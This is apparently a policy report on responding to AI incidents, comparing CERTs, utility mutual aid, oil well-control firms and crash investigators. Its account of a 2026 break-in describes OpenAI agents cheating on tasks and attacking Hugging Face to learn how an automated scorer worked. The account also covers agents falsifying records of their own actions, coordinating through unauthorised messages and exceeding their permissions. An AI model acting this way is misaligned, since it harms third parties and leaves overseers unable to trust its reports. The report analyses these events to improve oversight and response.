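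After nearly four decades, there is good evidence that these teams answer calls, issue warnings and win enough trust to last. Apart from the patching studies, there is little evidence that they reduce losses, partly because good comparisons are hard to find. Countries that build strong teams tend to have better security in other ways, and the attacks a team prevents leave little trace. An AI response team could do better by recording, from its first case, when the incident began, when the team was called and when the harm stopped. With a dozen cases a year, it would still take a long time to learn much.

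### AI response teams so far

Carnegie Mellon also set up what it describes as the first AI counterpart to a CERT. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team*, its AI Security Incident Response Team (AISIRT) began work in August 2023 and was fully operational by October. The team focuses on AI systems important to defence and national security organisations. It combines network engineers and system administrators with machine-learning specialists and researchers who study attackers, and calls in outside experts as needed.

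Outsiders know little about its cases. In Federal News Network's *A leading research group takes on the artificial intelligence cyber threat question*, Greg Touhill, director of the university's CERT division, said people had reported attacks on supply chains and algorithms, as well as scans meant to reveal how models were built. He gave no total and said all the reports were under embargo. Some of the problems arose because developers had skipped good software practice in a rush to release products.

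Touhill described two difficulties that any AI team will face. Large AI systems combine so many components, often across several cloud providers, that responders struggle to tell an attack from a defect. And if a system keeps changing as its data change, responders may never be able to reproduce a failure. Both are further reasons to preserve evidence before diagnosing the incident.

AISIRT was still active in mid-2026. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* describes FLARE-AI, an open-source website where anybody can report an AI flaw or incident and choose who receives the report. If the report goes to CERT/CC, its staff and AISIRT review it and, where warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected developers and vendors. Lauren McIlvenny, who leads AISIRT's work, says that people who find a flaw often tell only one vendor,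 although other companies' products may share it. Coordinating disclosure among vendors is half of a CERT's work, and AISIRT seems well placed to do it.

AISIRT only partly covers misbehaving models. Carnegie Mellon announced the team in *Software Engineering Institute Establishes AI Security Incident Response Team*, promising a response to "threats and security incidents emerging from advances in AI", which could include almost anything. McIlvenny's working definition of a vulnerability is narrower. It covers ordinary software flaws, weaknesses that let someone manipulate a machine-learning system, and flaws that enable combined attacks. CERT/CC treats some flaws in a model's behaviour as security problems, since its *Vulnerability Notes Database* includes a January 2025 entry on a way to get round ChatGPT-4o's safeguards, but that case involved a person manipulating the model.

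The Hugging Face break-in falls on both sides of this line. Hugging Face could have reported it to CERT/CC as an ordinary intrusion, but the OpenAI responders who found agents breaking rules on 27 June had no outside attacker to report, and AISIRT's public descriptions don't mention helping a developer contain its own model. In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, separates intentional AI failures, such as poisoned data and stolen models, from unintentional ones, which include unauthorised decisions and user error. Security teams train for intentional failures. When hospital triage software gradually starts ranking patients wrongly, the failure is unintentional, and so were the 2026 break-ins, at least from the developers' point of view.

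Specialists disagree about how far security methods carry over to AI. AISIRT's list of lessons from its first six months begins with the claim that AI vulnerabilities are cyber vulnerabilities. Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues argue in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that established methods of reporting security flaws don't meet all the needs of AI. OpenAI's experience in July gives both views some support, since its security fixes were necessary but did not stop the agents from finding another way out. A shared team would need both security engineers and people who study model behaviour.

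Other bodies have mostly produced guidance, or extended an existing security service to AI:

- CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) describes how the US cybersecurity agency and its industry partners share, triage and analyse reports about AI security.
- The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, has an AI security centre, now renamed the SISC, which looks for vulnerabilities and works with industry to counter them.
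- An industry coalition has published an incident response framework with playbooks for threats such as data poisoning and model theft, according to OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model Signing* (2025).
- Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, has written guidance for organisations' existing response teams. It warns that fixed procedures and patching are not enough for systems whose behaviour changes in use.

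None of these is a team that a lab could call for help containing a misbehaving model. The US government's AI Action Plan called for federal capacity to respond to AI incidents, but officials were still defining the task in May 2026, when Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented what they called a sketch of the problem space in *AI Incident Management*.

At a workshop held that month by NIST, the US standards agency, CrowdStrike's head of incident response presented a draft framework for investigating attacks on AI systems (NIST, 2026). Two months later CrowdStrike was working on OpenAI's break-in. Private companies may therefore build up the relevant experience first, and their contracts may stop them from sharing it. A FIRST task force had the same worry in 1997, after commercial teams grew to 39% of the membership. Slayton and Clarke find that the concern faded, and that movement of staff between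 universities, government and companies helped the field grow. Similar moves might help AI incident response grow, provided responders' contracts let them use what they learned.

Chatham House proposes that allied countries set up rapid-response teams of technical experts, based in the international network of AI safety institutes. The institutes are a sensible choice because they employ people who test advanced models, and some already have agreements with the labs. But they would sometimes have a conflict of interest. Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online while Britain's institute was testing it, so a response team from that institute would have been investigating its own employer.

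### How many incidents a team can handle at once

A hands-on team can run out of people. If a shared AI team receives 12 incidents a year and each occupies one crew for six weeks, an average of about 1.4 incidents (12 × 6/52) will be open at once.

If the incidents are independent and work on each starts immediately, the number open at any moment again follows a Poisson distribution. With *m* for the average of 1.4, the chance that exactly *k* are open is

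e^(−m) × m^k / k!

About 25% of the time there are no open incidents, and about 5% of the time, or 19 days a year, there are more than three. Three crews therefore seem to be enough. They would be busy for 72 of their 156 available weeks, a little under half.

That 5% makes the team look slightly better than it is. Once three incidents are open, no crew is free, and a new caller would have to wait or take a crew from somebody else. About one new incident in six would arrive then, which is two callers a year.

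The larger problem is that AI incidents are often not independent. Companies share models as well as contractors, and Carnegie Mellon warns that a flaw in one model can reappear in dozens of products built on it. The next table keeps the total at 12 incidents a year and changes only whether they arrive separately or in groups that share a cause.

| How the 12 incidents arrive | Average number open | Time with none open | Time with more than three open |
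|---|---|---|---|
| Separately | 1.4 | 25% | 5% |
| Four groups of three | 1.4 | 63% | 8% |
| Two groups of six | 1.4 | 79% | 21% |

The average workload is the same in every row, so a budget based on averages would fund the same team for all of them. With two groups of six, that team has nothing to do for more than three-quarters of the year and twice as many cases as crews for the rest, so at least half of its callers have to wait. Groups of three are much easier to handle, because three crews can take a whole group if no second group arrives within six weeks.

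A shared cause also makes the later cases easier. If the first of six cases takes six weeks, and the crew's findings cut each of the others to one week, the group needs 11 crew-weeks instead of 36. One crew could work out the cause at the first company while the other two helped the remaining five companies stop the immediate harm. A team might send people to the first case of a new kind, then coordinate by phone, as the CERTs did, once it has advice that works.

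The saving depends on responders recognising early that the cases are related, which they failed to do with the WANK worm in 1989. The saving is also smaller if companies' systems differ so much that the first crew's findings don't apply. If the flaw is in software that 200 hospitals use, the team can only advise them by phone, since no team could keep 200 crews.

Few companies seem to prepare for several incidents at once. After the 2026 break-ins, SANS Institute, a security training organisation, wrote a readiness check that includes whether a team has rehearsed handling two or more severe incidents in the same week. A shared AI team should rehearse six and decide in advance which victims to help first. The CERTs' experience with triage suggests putting attacks that are still spreading ahead of those that have stopped, even if the stopped ones did more damage.

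Sorting routine reports could overwhelm AI incident crews even without a severe incident, leaving them to coordinate from a distance as CERT/CC did. Participants at a July 2026 conference of the CVE Program (2026), which maintains the standard catalogue of software flaws, described duplicate reports, false positives and details that AI tools had made up. Separate staff should sort such reports and pass on only the cases that need a crew.

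Six permanent crews could cover a group of six, but under the two-group pattern all of them would be idle 79% of the time. Drills and near misses could fill some of those weeks, but each crew would still see only two severe incidents a year, compared with four if there were three crews. Three permanent crews with a list of people they can borrow would cost less and keep more experience in each crew, if the companies employing those people have already agreed to release them.

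## Mutual aid between companies and between states

Under mutual aid, organisations agree in advance to lend each other staff or equipment in an emergency. Electric companies, American states and national governments have all used it. A shared AI team with three crews could borrow more people this way, and AI labs could lend to one another even without a shared team.

### What an agreement has to settle

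An engineer who goes to help another company needs to know who will pay for the damage if they shut down the wrong machine, and whose orders to follow if the host company and their employer disagree.

Electric companies settled these questions long ago. The table compares the terms of Edison Electric Institute's *Mutual Assistance Agreement*, which covers investor-owned utilities in the United States, with two agreements between governments. The first is the Emergency Management Assistance Compact (EMAC), which Congress approved in 1996 and which lets US states help one another. The second is a treaty on nuclear and radiological emergencies that countries adopted through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster.

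| | Electric companies | US states (EMAC) | Countries (nuclear treaty) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | A member that needs help to restore or maintain service | A state whose governor has declared an emergency | Any member country, directly or through the IAEA |
| What members lend | Crews, supervisors, trucks and materials | Almost any state resource, including National Guard troops | Experts, equipment and medical treatment |
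| Who commands | The host instructs the visitors' supervisors, who direct their own crews | The host has operational control, but units keep their own leaders | The host directs the work; the lender names a leader for its own people |
| Who pays | The host, within 60 days of the final invoice | The host, unless the lender waives the cost | The host, unless the lender offers free help |
| Who is liable | The host, except for the lender's gross negligence or wilful misconduct | The host, which treats visitors as its own agents, with similar exceptions | The host, except for wilful misconduct; countries may opt out of this rule |
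| Secrets | No clause | No clause | Both sides must protect confidential information |
| When a lender may refuse | Always, and it may recall its crews at any time | When it needs the resources to protect itself | Whenever it decides it is not in a position to help |

In all three, the host takes on most of the cost and legal risk. Lenders gain little immediately except goodwill and the prospect of help in return, so they need this protection.

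Electric crews sent to help another company keep their own employer's safety rules but normally use the host's procedures for switching lines off and tagging them, because using two sets of switching rules on one network could kill someone. An AI engineer on loan would similarly have to follow the host's rules for isolating systems and preserving evidence.

The American Public Power Association's *Mutual Aid Agreement* (2024) is much shorter, at about a page. A member asks for help in writing, and another member helps if it wants to and sends an invoice within 90 days. The agreement does not cover command, liability or confidentiality. That may be good enough for organisations that repair similar power lines, but it would not reassure an AI lab.

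Regulated companies may also need permission to lend equipment. In February 2021, several New York utilities asked their regulator to let them transfer and lease equipment after cyberattacks. S&P Global (2021) reports that the regulator approved the request in July, five months later, which is longer than a company under attack can wait.

### Aid that has worked in real emergencies

Electric companies lend one another crews on a large scale. When Winter Storm Fern hit the southern and eastern United States in January 2026, more than 65,000 workers from at least 44 states were ready to start repairs, according to the Edison Electric Institute's *Close Industry-Government Coordination Supporting Around-the-Clock Restoration Efforts* (2026). Within five days of the storm's arrival, utilities had restored power to nearly 750,000 customers. The institute called the effort the largest since Superstorm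 Sandy in 2012, according to T&D World's *Two Weeks After Fern* (2026).

These figures don't show how much longer the outages would have lasted without visiting crews. But no utility could afford to keep thousands of spare line workers for a storm that comes once in a decade, so borrowing them probably shortened the outages a lot.

States sent about 800 people through EMAC after the hurricanes of 2004, and about 66,000 after hurricanes Katrina and Rita in 2005. About 70% of the 2005 group were National Guard troops. The same legal terms applied in both years, so governors did not have to negotiate new ones while New Orleans was flooded. However, the US Government Accountability Office later found that some states had waited a long time to be repaid.

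EMAC also has "A-Teams", small groups trained to help an affected state request aid and handle the paperwork. *Cyber Mutual Assistance Workshop Report* (Monken, Maymi and colleagues, 2018) suggests that cyber aid may need an equivalent. AI incident response probably needs one too, since a company that has never had an incident may not know what to ask for. The duty analyst at a matching point could do this job.

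The nuclear treaty has been used far less often, but the cases resemble severe AI incidents more closely because so few people have relevant experience. In December 2001, three men collecting firewood near the Georgian village of Lia found two abandoned radioactive sources and spent the night beside them for warmth. Georgia asked the IAEA for help. The agency sent specialists to help recover the sources, and hospitals in France and Russia each treated one of the injured men. The IAEA now keeps a register, the Response and Assistance Network, of the teams, laboratories and hospitals that countries are willing to offer, similar to the roster that a matching point for AI incidents would keep.

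In each of these cases the damage was limited to one region, and most of those who could have lent help could see that they were safe. Utilities could even use the weather forecast to move crews before the storm arrived.

### Cyber aid and shared flaws

The electric industry has tried to extend its mutual aid for storms to cyberattacks. Monken and colleagues report on a 2016 workshop, held when the regional aid groups lent only routine resources such as trucks, repair workers, poles and wires. Lending cyber staff is harder because the borrower needs to know which operating systems and programming languages they understand, whether they have security clearances, and whether they can work on grid control systems as well as office computers.

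The industry's Cyber Mutual Assistance programme began that year. The Electricity Subsector Coordinating Council (ESCC) describes it in *The ESCC's Cyber Mutual Assistance Program*. Each member appoints a coordinator with technical expertise and the authority to act for the company. A member that needs help can contact one coordinator or all of them. Joining is free. Help is voluntary, short-term and advisory, and the company receiving it covers the helper's expenses.

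Cyber experts see more secrets than line workers do, so members must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The version in the *Public Power Cyber Incident Response Playbook* covers everything a helper learns, including what they see on a computer screen. Members may use the information only for the programme or to respond to an actual or threatened cyber emergency that puts their own systems at risk. A member that leaves must return or destroy the information and keep it secret for another ten years.

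The exception for a member's own systems would be valuable to AI labs. A Google engineer who had helped OpenAI could then check Google's agents for the same behaviour. But members may not pass information to third parties without permission, so on a strict reading the engineer could not warn Meta. An AI version should let helpers reuse their methods and share a plain description of the failure, even if everything else stays secret, so that companies other than the two involved can learn from each case.

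*Testimony of Adrienne Lotto* (Lotto, 2026) reports that by January 2026 the programme had 200 members serving more than 85% of US electricity customers. Between emergencies, members also get alerts from fellow members, briefings on new threats, and help with improving security before an attack, according to the American Public Power Association's *What is Cyber Mutual Assistance?* (2026).

There is much less public evidence that members have lent experts in an emergency. Lotto's testimony describes the public power association's first cyber mutual aid exercise, in autumn 2025, but no real case of one utility's experts helping another. Members may rarely have needed help, or the non-disclosure agreement may have kept such cases confidential.

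Control Global's *Cyber Mutual Aid for Electric Utilities* argues that the scheme would fail in a serious attack on the systems that control the grid. Other utilities may be willing to help the first victim. But if attackers hit a second utility in another region the next day, every company with the same equipment will keep its experts at home in case it is next.

This seems right for an attack that spreads through common equipment, although utilities with different equipment could still help. The scenarios in the *Public Power Cyber Incident Response Playbook* also fit the argument. When one vendor's device has a flaw, the utility asks programme members for help with patching. In the most severe scenario, several utilities report similar attacks within a day, and the federal government sends the response teams.

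AI labs were in a similar position in July 2026. Within days of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic was dealing with break-ins of its own, so many of the people best qualified to help OpenAI would have been busy.

AI also has few potential lenders. Suppose that one of six labs needs help and that each of the other five independently turns down half of all requests. The chance that all five refuse is about 3%. If three of them are busy checking their own systems, the chance that the other two both refuse is 25%. Storm aid can let any lender refuse because there are so many others.

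### Paying for specialists instead of borrowing them

A standing team with no models of its own to protect would not have to hold responders back for its own defense. The EU's Cybersecurity Reserve, which a 2025 law created, takes this approach. The EU signs contracts in advance with private security firms, and national authorities can call on them when a serious incident hits essential services. ENISA took charge of the Reserve in August 2025, with €36 million for three years. The law allows up to 48 hours to answer a request, which is too slow to stop an attack like the one on Hugging Face but fast enough to help investigate it. The firms can spend any unused time on prevention and preparation.

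Little public information exists about emergencies the Reserve has handled, so for now it is better evidence of how to write contracts than of how to respond to emergencies. It would also be of limited use to AI developers. A European hospital could get help through its government after an AI agent broke into its network, but the Reserve would not help a Californian lab contain its own model.

The oil industry has been paying for specialists for much longer. Few oil companies ever have a serious blowout, an uncontrolled release from a well, but well-control firms such as Boots & Coots and Wild Well Control work on one after another. In 1991, retreating Iraqi troops set fire to more than 600 wells in Kuwait. A handful of these firms began fighting the fires, and more than two dozen teams eventually joined in. The crews had put out all the fires by November, though some experts had expected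 them to burn for years.

The response to the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig explosion, which killed 11 people in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, needed equipment as well as expertise. BP could hire well-control specialists, but nobody had equipment ready to close a damaged well 1,500 metres under water. Engineers tried a containment dome and then heavy drilling mud, but both failed, and it took them 87 days to stop the flow with a cap.

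Less than a week later, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell announced a plan to spend $1 billion on a shared containment system. They set up the Marine Well Containment Company, which keeps equipment on standby for its members and sells access to other operators. US regulators require operators to show that they have access to such equipment before drilling in deep water, so a company can't save money by staying out and hoping for help. A second group, HWCG, keeps its costs down by relying partly on ships that do ordinary work between emergencies. Its members also agree to lend one another staff and equipment.

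In 2012 Shell and the containment company lowered a capping device to a depth of nearly 7,000 feet in a government-supervised exercise. The company has no public record of stopping a real deepwater blowout, so its equipment has worked only in drills, while the well-control firms have decades of experience with real cases.

The same arrangement would cost AI labs very little. If a standing team had three crews of six and each person cost $1 million a year, six labs would each pay $3 million a year. The staff would not return to a competitor's research group after each case, so one of the main objections to lending engineers would not apply. The team's equivalent of the capping device would be access rights, analysis tools and computing power that labs had approved and tested beforehand. Without those, its experts could spend the first days of an emergency waiting for access.

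A standing team of experts from outside the labs may know little about next year's models, whereas a capping device will probably fit next year's well. The labs would also control the people who see their worst failures, which is a bigger problem when those people investigate an incident than when they contain it. In most places, no regulator requires a lab to have such help available before it trains a model, so the companies that most need a team could decline to pay for one.

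### What AI labs could lend one another

Borrowing an engineer from a rival is hardest when the work involves the model itself. An engineer with full access could copy its weights. A non-disclosure agreement can require the engineer to destroy documents, but they could still remember how the borrowing lab trained the model. Many other tasks would reveal much less.

| Task | What the helper would see | Could a rival do it? |
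|---|---|---|
| Help the victim investigate and recover | The victim's systems, but not the lab's | Yes, if the victim agrees |
| Supply methods for searching records | Nothing, because each lab runs the search itself | Yes |
| Analyse logs of an agent's actions | Names of internal systems and possibly research plans | Yes, once the lab has removed its secrets |
| Test the model's behaviour through a restricted connection | What an unreleased model can do | Perhaps, but a neutral tester would be better |
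| Find and stop every copy of the model | The layout of the lab's computing clusters, with powerful access rights | No |
| Examine or retrain the weights | The lab's most valuable secrets | No |

Victim support looks the most promising. In July, a lab uninvolved in the attack could have lent Hugging Face a few analysts and a model without the safeguards that blocked Hugging Face's requests. The lab would not have needed access to OpenAI's systems, but Hugging Face would have had to trust it with records that contained stolen credentials.

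Search methods are the easiest kind of help to share when everyone is in trouble at once. If Anthropic gave other labs the code for a search like the one that uncovered its break-ins, with examples of what to look for, they could run it on their own records. One lab's work could help five others on the same day without any engineers traveling. This largely avoids Control Global's objection, although each lab would need to adapt the code to its own records.

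Log analysis falls in between, because lists of commands and network connections are fairly safe to share, but a rival could use large amounts of a model's written reasoning to train its own model. Removing secrets from logs also takes skilled people away from the emergency. Labs could reduce this work by agreeing on a log format that keeps an agent's actions separate from its reasoning and from the details of the research.

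Behavioural testing requires less trust in the tester than work on the weights, because the lab can keep the model on its own machines and record every request. A competitor running the tests would still learn how capable an unreleased model was. METR and Redwood Research, which examined OpenAI's agents after the July break-in, don't sell competing models. Groups like these could provide most of this help if they had enough staff.

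Deployers would lend different kinds of help. When triage software fails, a hospital may need AI experts less urgently than nurses who can sort patients by hand. Hospitals already have arrangements for sharing staff in disasters. But if a faulty update affects every customer of one vendor, all of those hospitals will need their own nurses. A mutual aid group should therefore include hospitals that use another vendor's triage software or none.

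Before an emergency, labs would also have to make sure their agreement complies with competition law. If it lets every lab refuse any request, it should at least require a quick answer, so that a lab in trouble doesn't waste hours waiting for a refusal.

### Exchanging plans in advance

Even without lending staff, companies could tell one another what they intend to do in an emergency. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that labs' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm and neglect how organisations would respond together if prevention failed. As a result, people in a crisis would have critical conversations for the first time, or make decisions without knowing how others were reasoning.

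Mengesha attributes this gap to companies' incentives rather than to an oversight. A lab that prepares for emergencies pays for staff and may have to slow its work, while the benefits go to everyone. Precise plans also limit what managers can do later, and a lab may prefer to leave rivals and regulators uncertain about its plans. Mengesha cites experiments in which players had to pool money to avoid a climate catastrophe. When players did not know the threshold for catastrophe, cooperation collapsed, even among those who wanted to cooperate.

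The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel with rotating members would write the scenarios. One might involve a model that has copied itself out of a lab but can't improve itself, so that nobody knows how dangerous it is. Labs, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Drills and real incidents would lead to new scenarios. The scenarios could be widely available, with the plans restricted to those who need them.

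A lab might promise, for example, to stop all copies of a model within an hour if one of the lab's agents running on it entered another company's systems, and to send the victim a list of the agent's accounts and server addresses. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had exchanged plans like this, they might not have needed four days to discover that they were investigating the same break-in. OpenAI would still have had to realise that its own agents might be responsible, which no plan could guarantee.

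Comparing plans could also show that several companies were relying on the same people. If all six labs intended to call the same security firm, each plan might look sound on its own, but the firm could not send its best team to all of them at once.

Storm aid suggests that companies can sometimes overcome the incentive problem. Utilities lend crews because the host utility pays for them and because they expect to need help later. Mutual aid between labs could work the same way for isolated incidents. It works less well for preparations that nobody reimburses, such as writing plans and running drills. Mengesha's argument is more convincing for those.

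Mengesha would reward companies for filing good plans with lighter regulation, public computing resources or government contracts. Companies might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when their own declared trigger was met. Bonds could make promises more believable, but they would give a company a reason to set its triggers so high that it never had to act. The independent panel would need the power to reject such plans. Nobody has tried the registry, and the labs could start more quickly by exchanging contacts, triggers and first actions directly.

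Labs already publish some plans that depend on what other labs do. Mengesha points out that Anthropic's policy has allowed it to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer reaches a dangerous capability without them. But this plan loosens a commitment and doesn't help anyone respond to an incident.

### The August 2026 letter

On 27 August 2026, more than 100 companies published an open letter calling for a global effort to strengthen cyber defence (Crellin, 2026, *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*). The signatories of the letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Hugging Face and CrowdStrike. Of the four developers with known break-ins in 2026, only Meta is not on the published list.

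The letter asks the most advanced AI companies to give defenders access to their models, "significant funding", training and hands-on support, especially where hospitals, water companies and other essential services lack money. It also asks them to share tools and response playbooks, and to make sure people can trace an AI agent's identity. Traceable agents would have helped Hugging Face, which did not know whose model had attacked it.

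But the letter contains no sums of money, deadlines or duty to assist anyone, so a signer could decline to help another lab without breaking any specific promise. It deals mainly with attackers who use AI, so it has no procedure for a lab that has lost control of its own model. It also leaves open nearly everything that a mutual aid agreement settles, including who may ask for help, who commands the helpers, who is liable for their mistakes and how they must handle secrets.

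## Outside investigators and the access they get

Borrowed engineers can help a company stop an incident, but they usually leave before anyone knows why it happened. A root-cause investigation can last months. A company can investigate itself, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, but its staff have probably never investigated a similar case and may not want to find that their own decisions were at fault. In aviation, the investigators are permanent and work for neither the airline nor the manufacturer.

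### How crash investigators stay in practice

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and significant accidents in other forms of transport, determines their probable causes and recommends changes.

Major airline crashes are too rare to keep investigators in practice. No US passenger airline had one between February 2009, when a Colgan Air flight crashed near Buffalo, and January 2025, when an army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided over Washington. In between, investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) worked on more than a thousand accidents a year, most of them involving small private aircraft. Their investigation of the Washington collision produced 74 findings and 50 recommendations (NTSB, 2026). AI investigators could stay in practice the same way, by investigating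 agents that cheat or exceed their permissions. METR's catalogue alone has 44 such cases.

After a crash, the airline must notify the board immediately and preserve the wreckage and records. An on-call team travels to the site, usually within a day. The board can enter premises, test parts, and subpoena documents and witnesses. Its lead investigator sets up groups to examine subjects such as the engines, the weather and the crew's performance. The board publishes the factual evidence, and its members then vote on the probable cause, typically one to two years after a major crash.

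No agency could employ experts on every aircraft, so the board makes the companies involved "parties" to the investigation. The companies supply engineers who help gather facts under the board's direction, but they take no part in its final analysis. Lawyers and insurers may not represent them. Parties must keep what they learn confidential. In June 2024, Boeing gave reporters unpublished details about a panel that had blown off one of its aircraft in flight. The board cut off Boeing's access to information from the investigation and said it would subpoena the company to appear at a hearing.

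Someone investigating an AI incident would also need help from the lab's engineers, because nobody outside a lab knows its systems well enough to work without them. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, pointed out a weakness of this arrangement in a review of crash investigations around 2000. Companies that supply engineers often face lawsuits over the same crash, so they have a reason to steer the investigation away from their own mistakes.

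The board doesn't decide who is legally to blame. US law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, although courts can use the factual evidence its investigators collect. If a crash looks like a deliberate crime, the FBI takes the lead. The board can't order anyone to adopt its recommendations. It began calling for automatic braking systems on trains around 1970, but Congress did not require them until 2008, after a collision in Los Angeles killed 25 people.

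Flying has become much safer since the board began work in 1967, but engines, training and air traffic control have also improved, so nobody can say how much investigators contributed. The record better supports a narrower claim, that a permanent agency can keep skilled people ready for an event that happens once in 16 years.

Other countries can use those skills too. Under international rules, the country where a crash happens leads the investigation, and the countries where the aircraft was designed and built may send representatives. The lead country can also delegate part or all of the work. When a Jeju Air jet crashed in South Korea in December 2024, killing 179 people, the country had not had a major airliner crash at home since 2002. Korean investigators could not read a damaged flight recorder, so they took it to the NTSB's laboratory in Washington. The plane's recorders had stopped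 about four minutes before the crash, so even experts could not recover data from those final minutes. AI investigators will have the same problem if an AI company keeps poor logs.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States has already tried to copy the NTSB for computer security. President Biden ordered the Department of Homeland Security to create the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and the department launched it in February 2022. Its members were government officials and private-sector experts who kept their other jobs.

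The board completed three reviews:

- In 2022 it examined Log4j, a piece of free software with a serious flaw that countless other programs had inherited. It warned that vulnerable copies could remain in use for a decade or longer.
- In 2023 it examined Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who had broken into large companies with fairly simple tricks.
- In 2024 it examined how hackers linked to China had read the email of senior US officials through Microsoft's cloud service. It concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that the company's security culture was inadequate.

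The Microsoft review is the best example of what outsiders can add. In September 2023 Microsoft published an explanation of how the hackers had probably obtained a critical digital key. By November it had told the review board that this explanation was inaccurate, but it corrected the public version only in March 2024, after the board had asked repeatedly. Anthropic also had to revise its first account of its break-ins. Companies under pressure seem prone to settle on an explanation too early, and an investigator who keeps asking can catch the mistake.

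Microsoft cooperated, but the board had no subpoena power and could not have forced it to. The department asked Congress for that power, and Congress did not act. Biden's order had told the board to start with SolarWinds, a major Russian espionage campaign that had reached several federal agencies. The board reviewed Log4j instead and never reviewed SolarWinds in full.

Critics also objected to conflicts of interest. Some members worked for companies that compete with those under review or sell security products to their customers, and the officials on the board came from agencies whose own failures might need investigating. The deputy chair, for instance, was a Google executive, so another member filled that role for the review of Microsoft, one of Google's main rivals. Stepping aside limits such conflicts, but it can remove the people who know most about the subject. Several experts urged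 Congress to give the board full-time investigators.

In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including this one. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign against American telephone companies, and never published a report on it. There is little public sign that anyone has revived the board. In a September 2026 article quoted in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that no government agency had both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the Hugging Face incident.

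The board's short life shows how little protection an executive order gives. The NTSB gets its powers from statute, and its members serve fixed terms. This protection is only partial, since the White House removed a member in May 2025, but the NTSB's permanent staff kept working.

### Six days at OpenAI

With no public investigator available, OpenAI invited a private team. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, agreed the terms with OpenAI on 29 July 2026. They spent six days at the company over three visits and published their report on 26 August.

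OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July, though METR says virtually all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigators therefore did not examine the unauthorised messaging that began in May, or the attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure that continued after 13 July. Six of their seven questions were about which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, about whether the test itself had encouraged the behaviour.

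The terms also excluded several things that responders elsewhere would want to know: whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the intrusion had gone, whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate, and how training had produced the behaviour.

OpenAI did not pay for the work, but it gave the investigators free use of its models, worth about $400,000. It could remove any non-public information from their report. In return, they could describe the scope and terms of the inquiry and tell readers whether OpenAI had removed anything important. They say it removed nothing important except where the report notes it. According to METR, OpenAI limited them to 30 direct quotations from the models' written reasoning, although their private report to the company had more than 100. The investigators also changed some of the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response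 to OpenAI's comments.

During their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 records of individual agents' work, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. A sample chosen that way will overrepresent agents that took part in the attack. They did not get a broader set until the third visit, when they received 1,196 records covering agents that had used the main channel for unauthorised messages. They revised their report substantially after each return visit. For example, until the third visit they thought the name of one coordinating agent referred to a phase of a project.

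To check the broader set for gaps, the investigators picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. The results suggested that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. However, OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the records, and the investigators could not search its systems themselves.

They also could not run the main model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible safety measure, but it meant that nobody could test whether the model would behave the same way again.

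The records were also far too long for people to read. Many ran to several million tokens, the word fragments that models process. Even at one million tokens each, reading 1,300 records at 250 words a minute would take one person more than 30 working years. The investigators used AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack, for most of the reading. They caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. In a future inquiry, a model from another developer could check a sample of the results.

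### What the outsiders found

The inquiry's main finding was that the agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could hide their cheating from it. Early accounts said the agents wanted to steal the answers to their test, but METR and Redwood concluded that they could already produce answers that would pass. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and the answer to its seventh question was that this had pushed them to look for ways to cheat.

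*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) compares METR and Redwood's report with the one OpenAI published the same day. METR and Redwood gave much more detail about how the agents had organised themselves. They counted about 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages and about 700 that had joined the attack. They also found that agents had worked on falsifying the records of their own actions and had succeeded on a small scale in about 7% of the records examined. OpenAI's report covered the events before and after the attack but did not include the instructions OpenAI had given the agents. METR and Redwood did not print the instructions in full, but reported that they clearly restricted how agents could solve their tasks.

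These findings would change what the next responder does. A lab can lock answers away if agents want them, but if agents want to hide cheating, it also needs to remove impossible tasks and store its logs where agents can't alter them. As a general lesson, METR advised other companies in October to protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as critical security systems.

In six days, the investigators established what the agents had done and corrected the public account of why, but they did not have time to explain where the behaviour came from. OpenAI deserves some credit for inviting them back twice and supplying better data when they complained about gaps. But it chose the dates, and the questions needed its approval, so the inquiry is weak evidence of what a company would allow if it expected worse findings.

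### What a full investigation would need

METR had described a more ambitious kind of inquiry on 28 July, the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. It wants companies to keep systematic records of incidents in which agents defy their users or developers, and to investigate the worst in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly.

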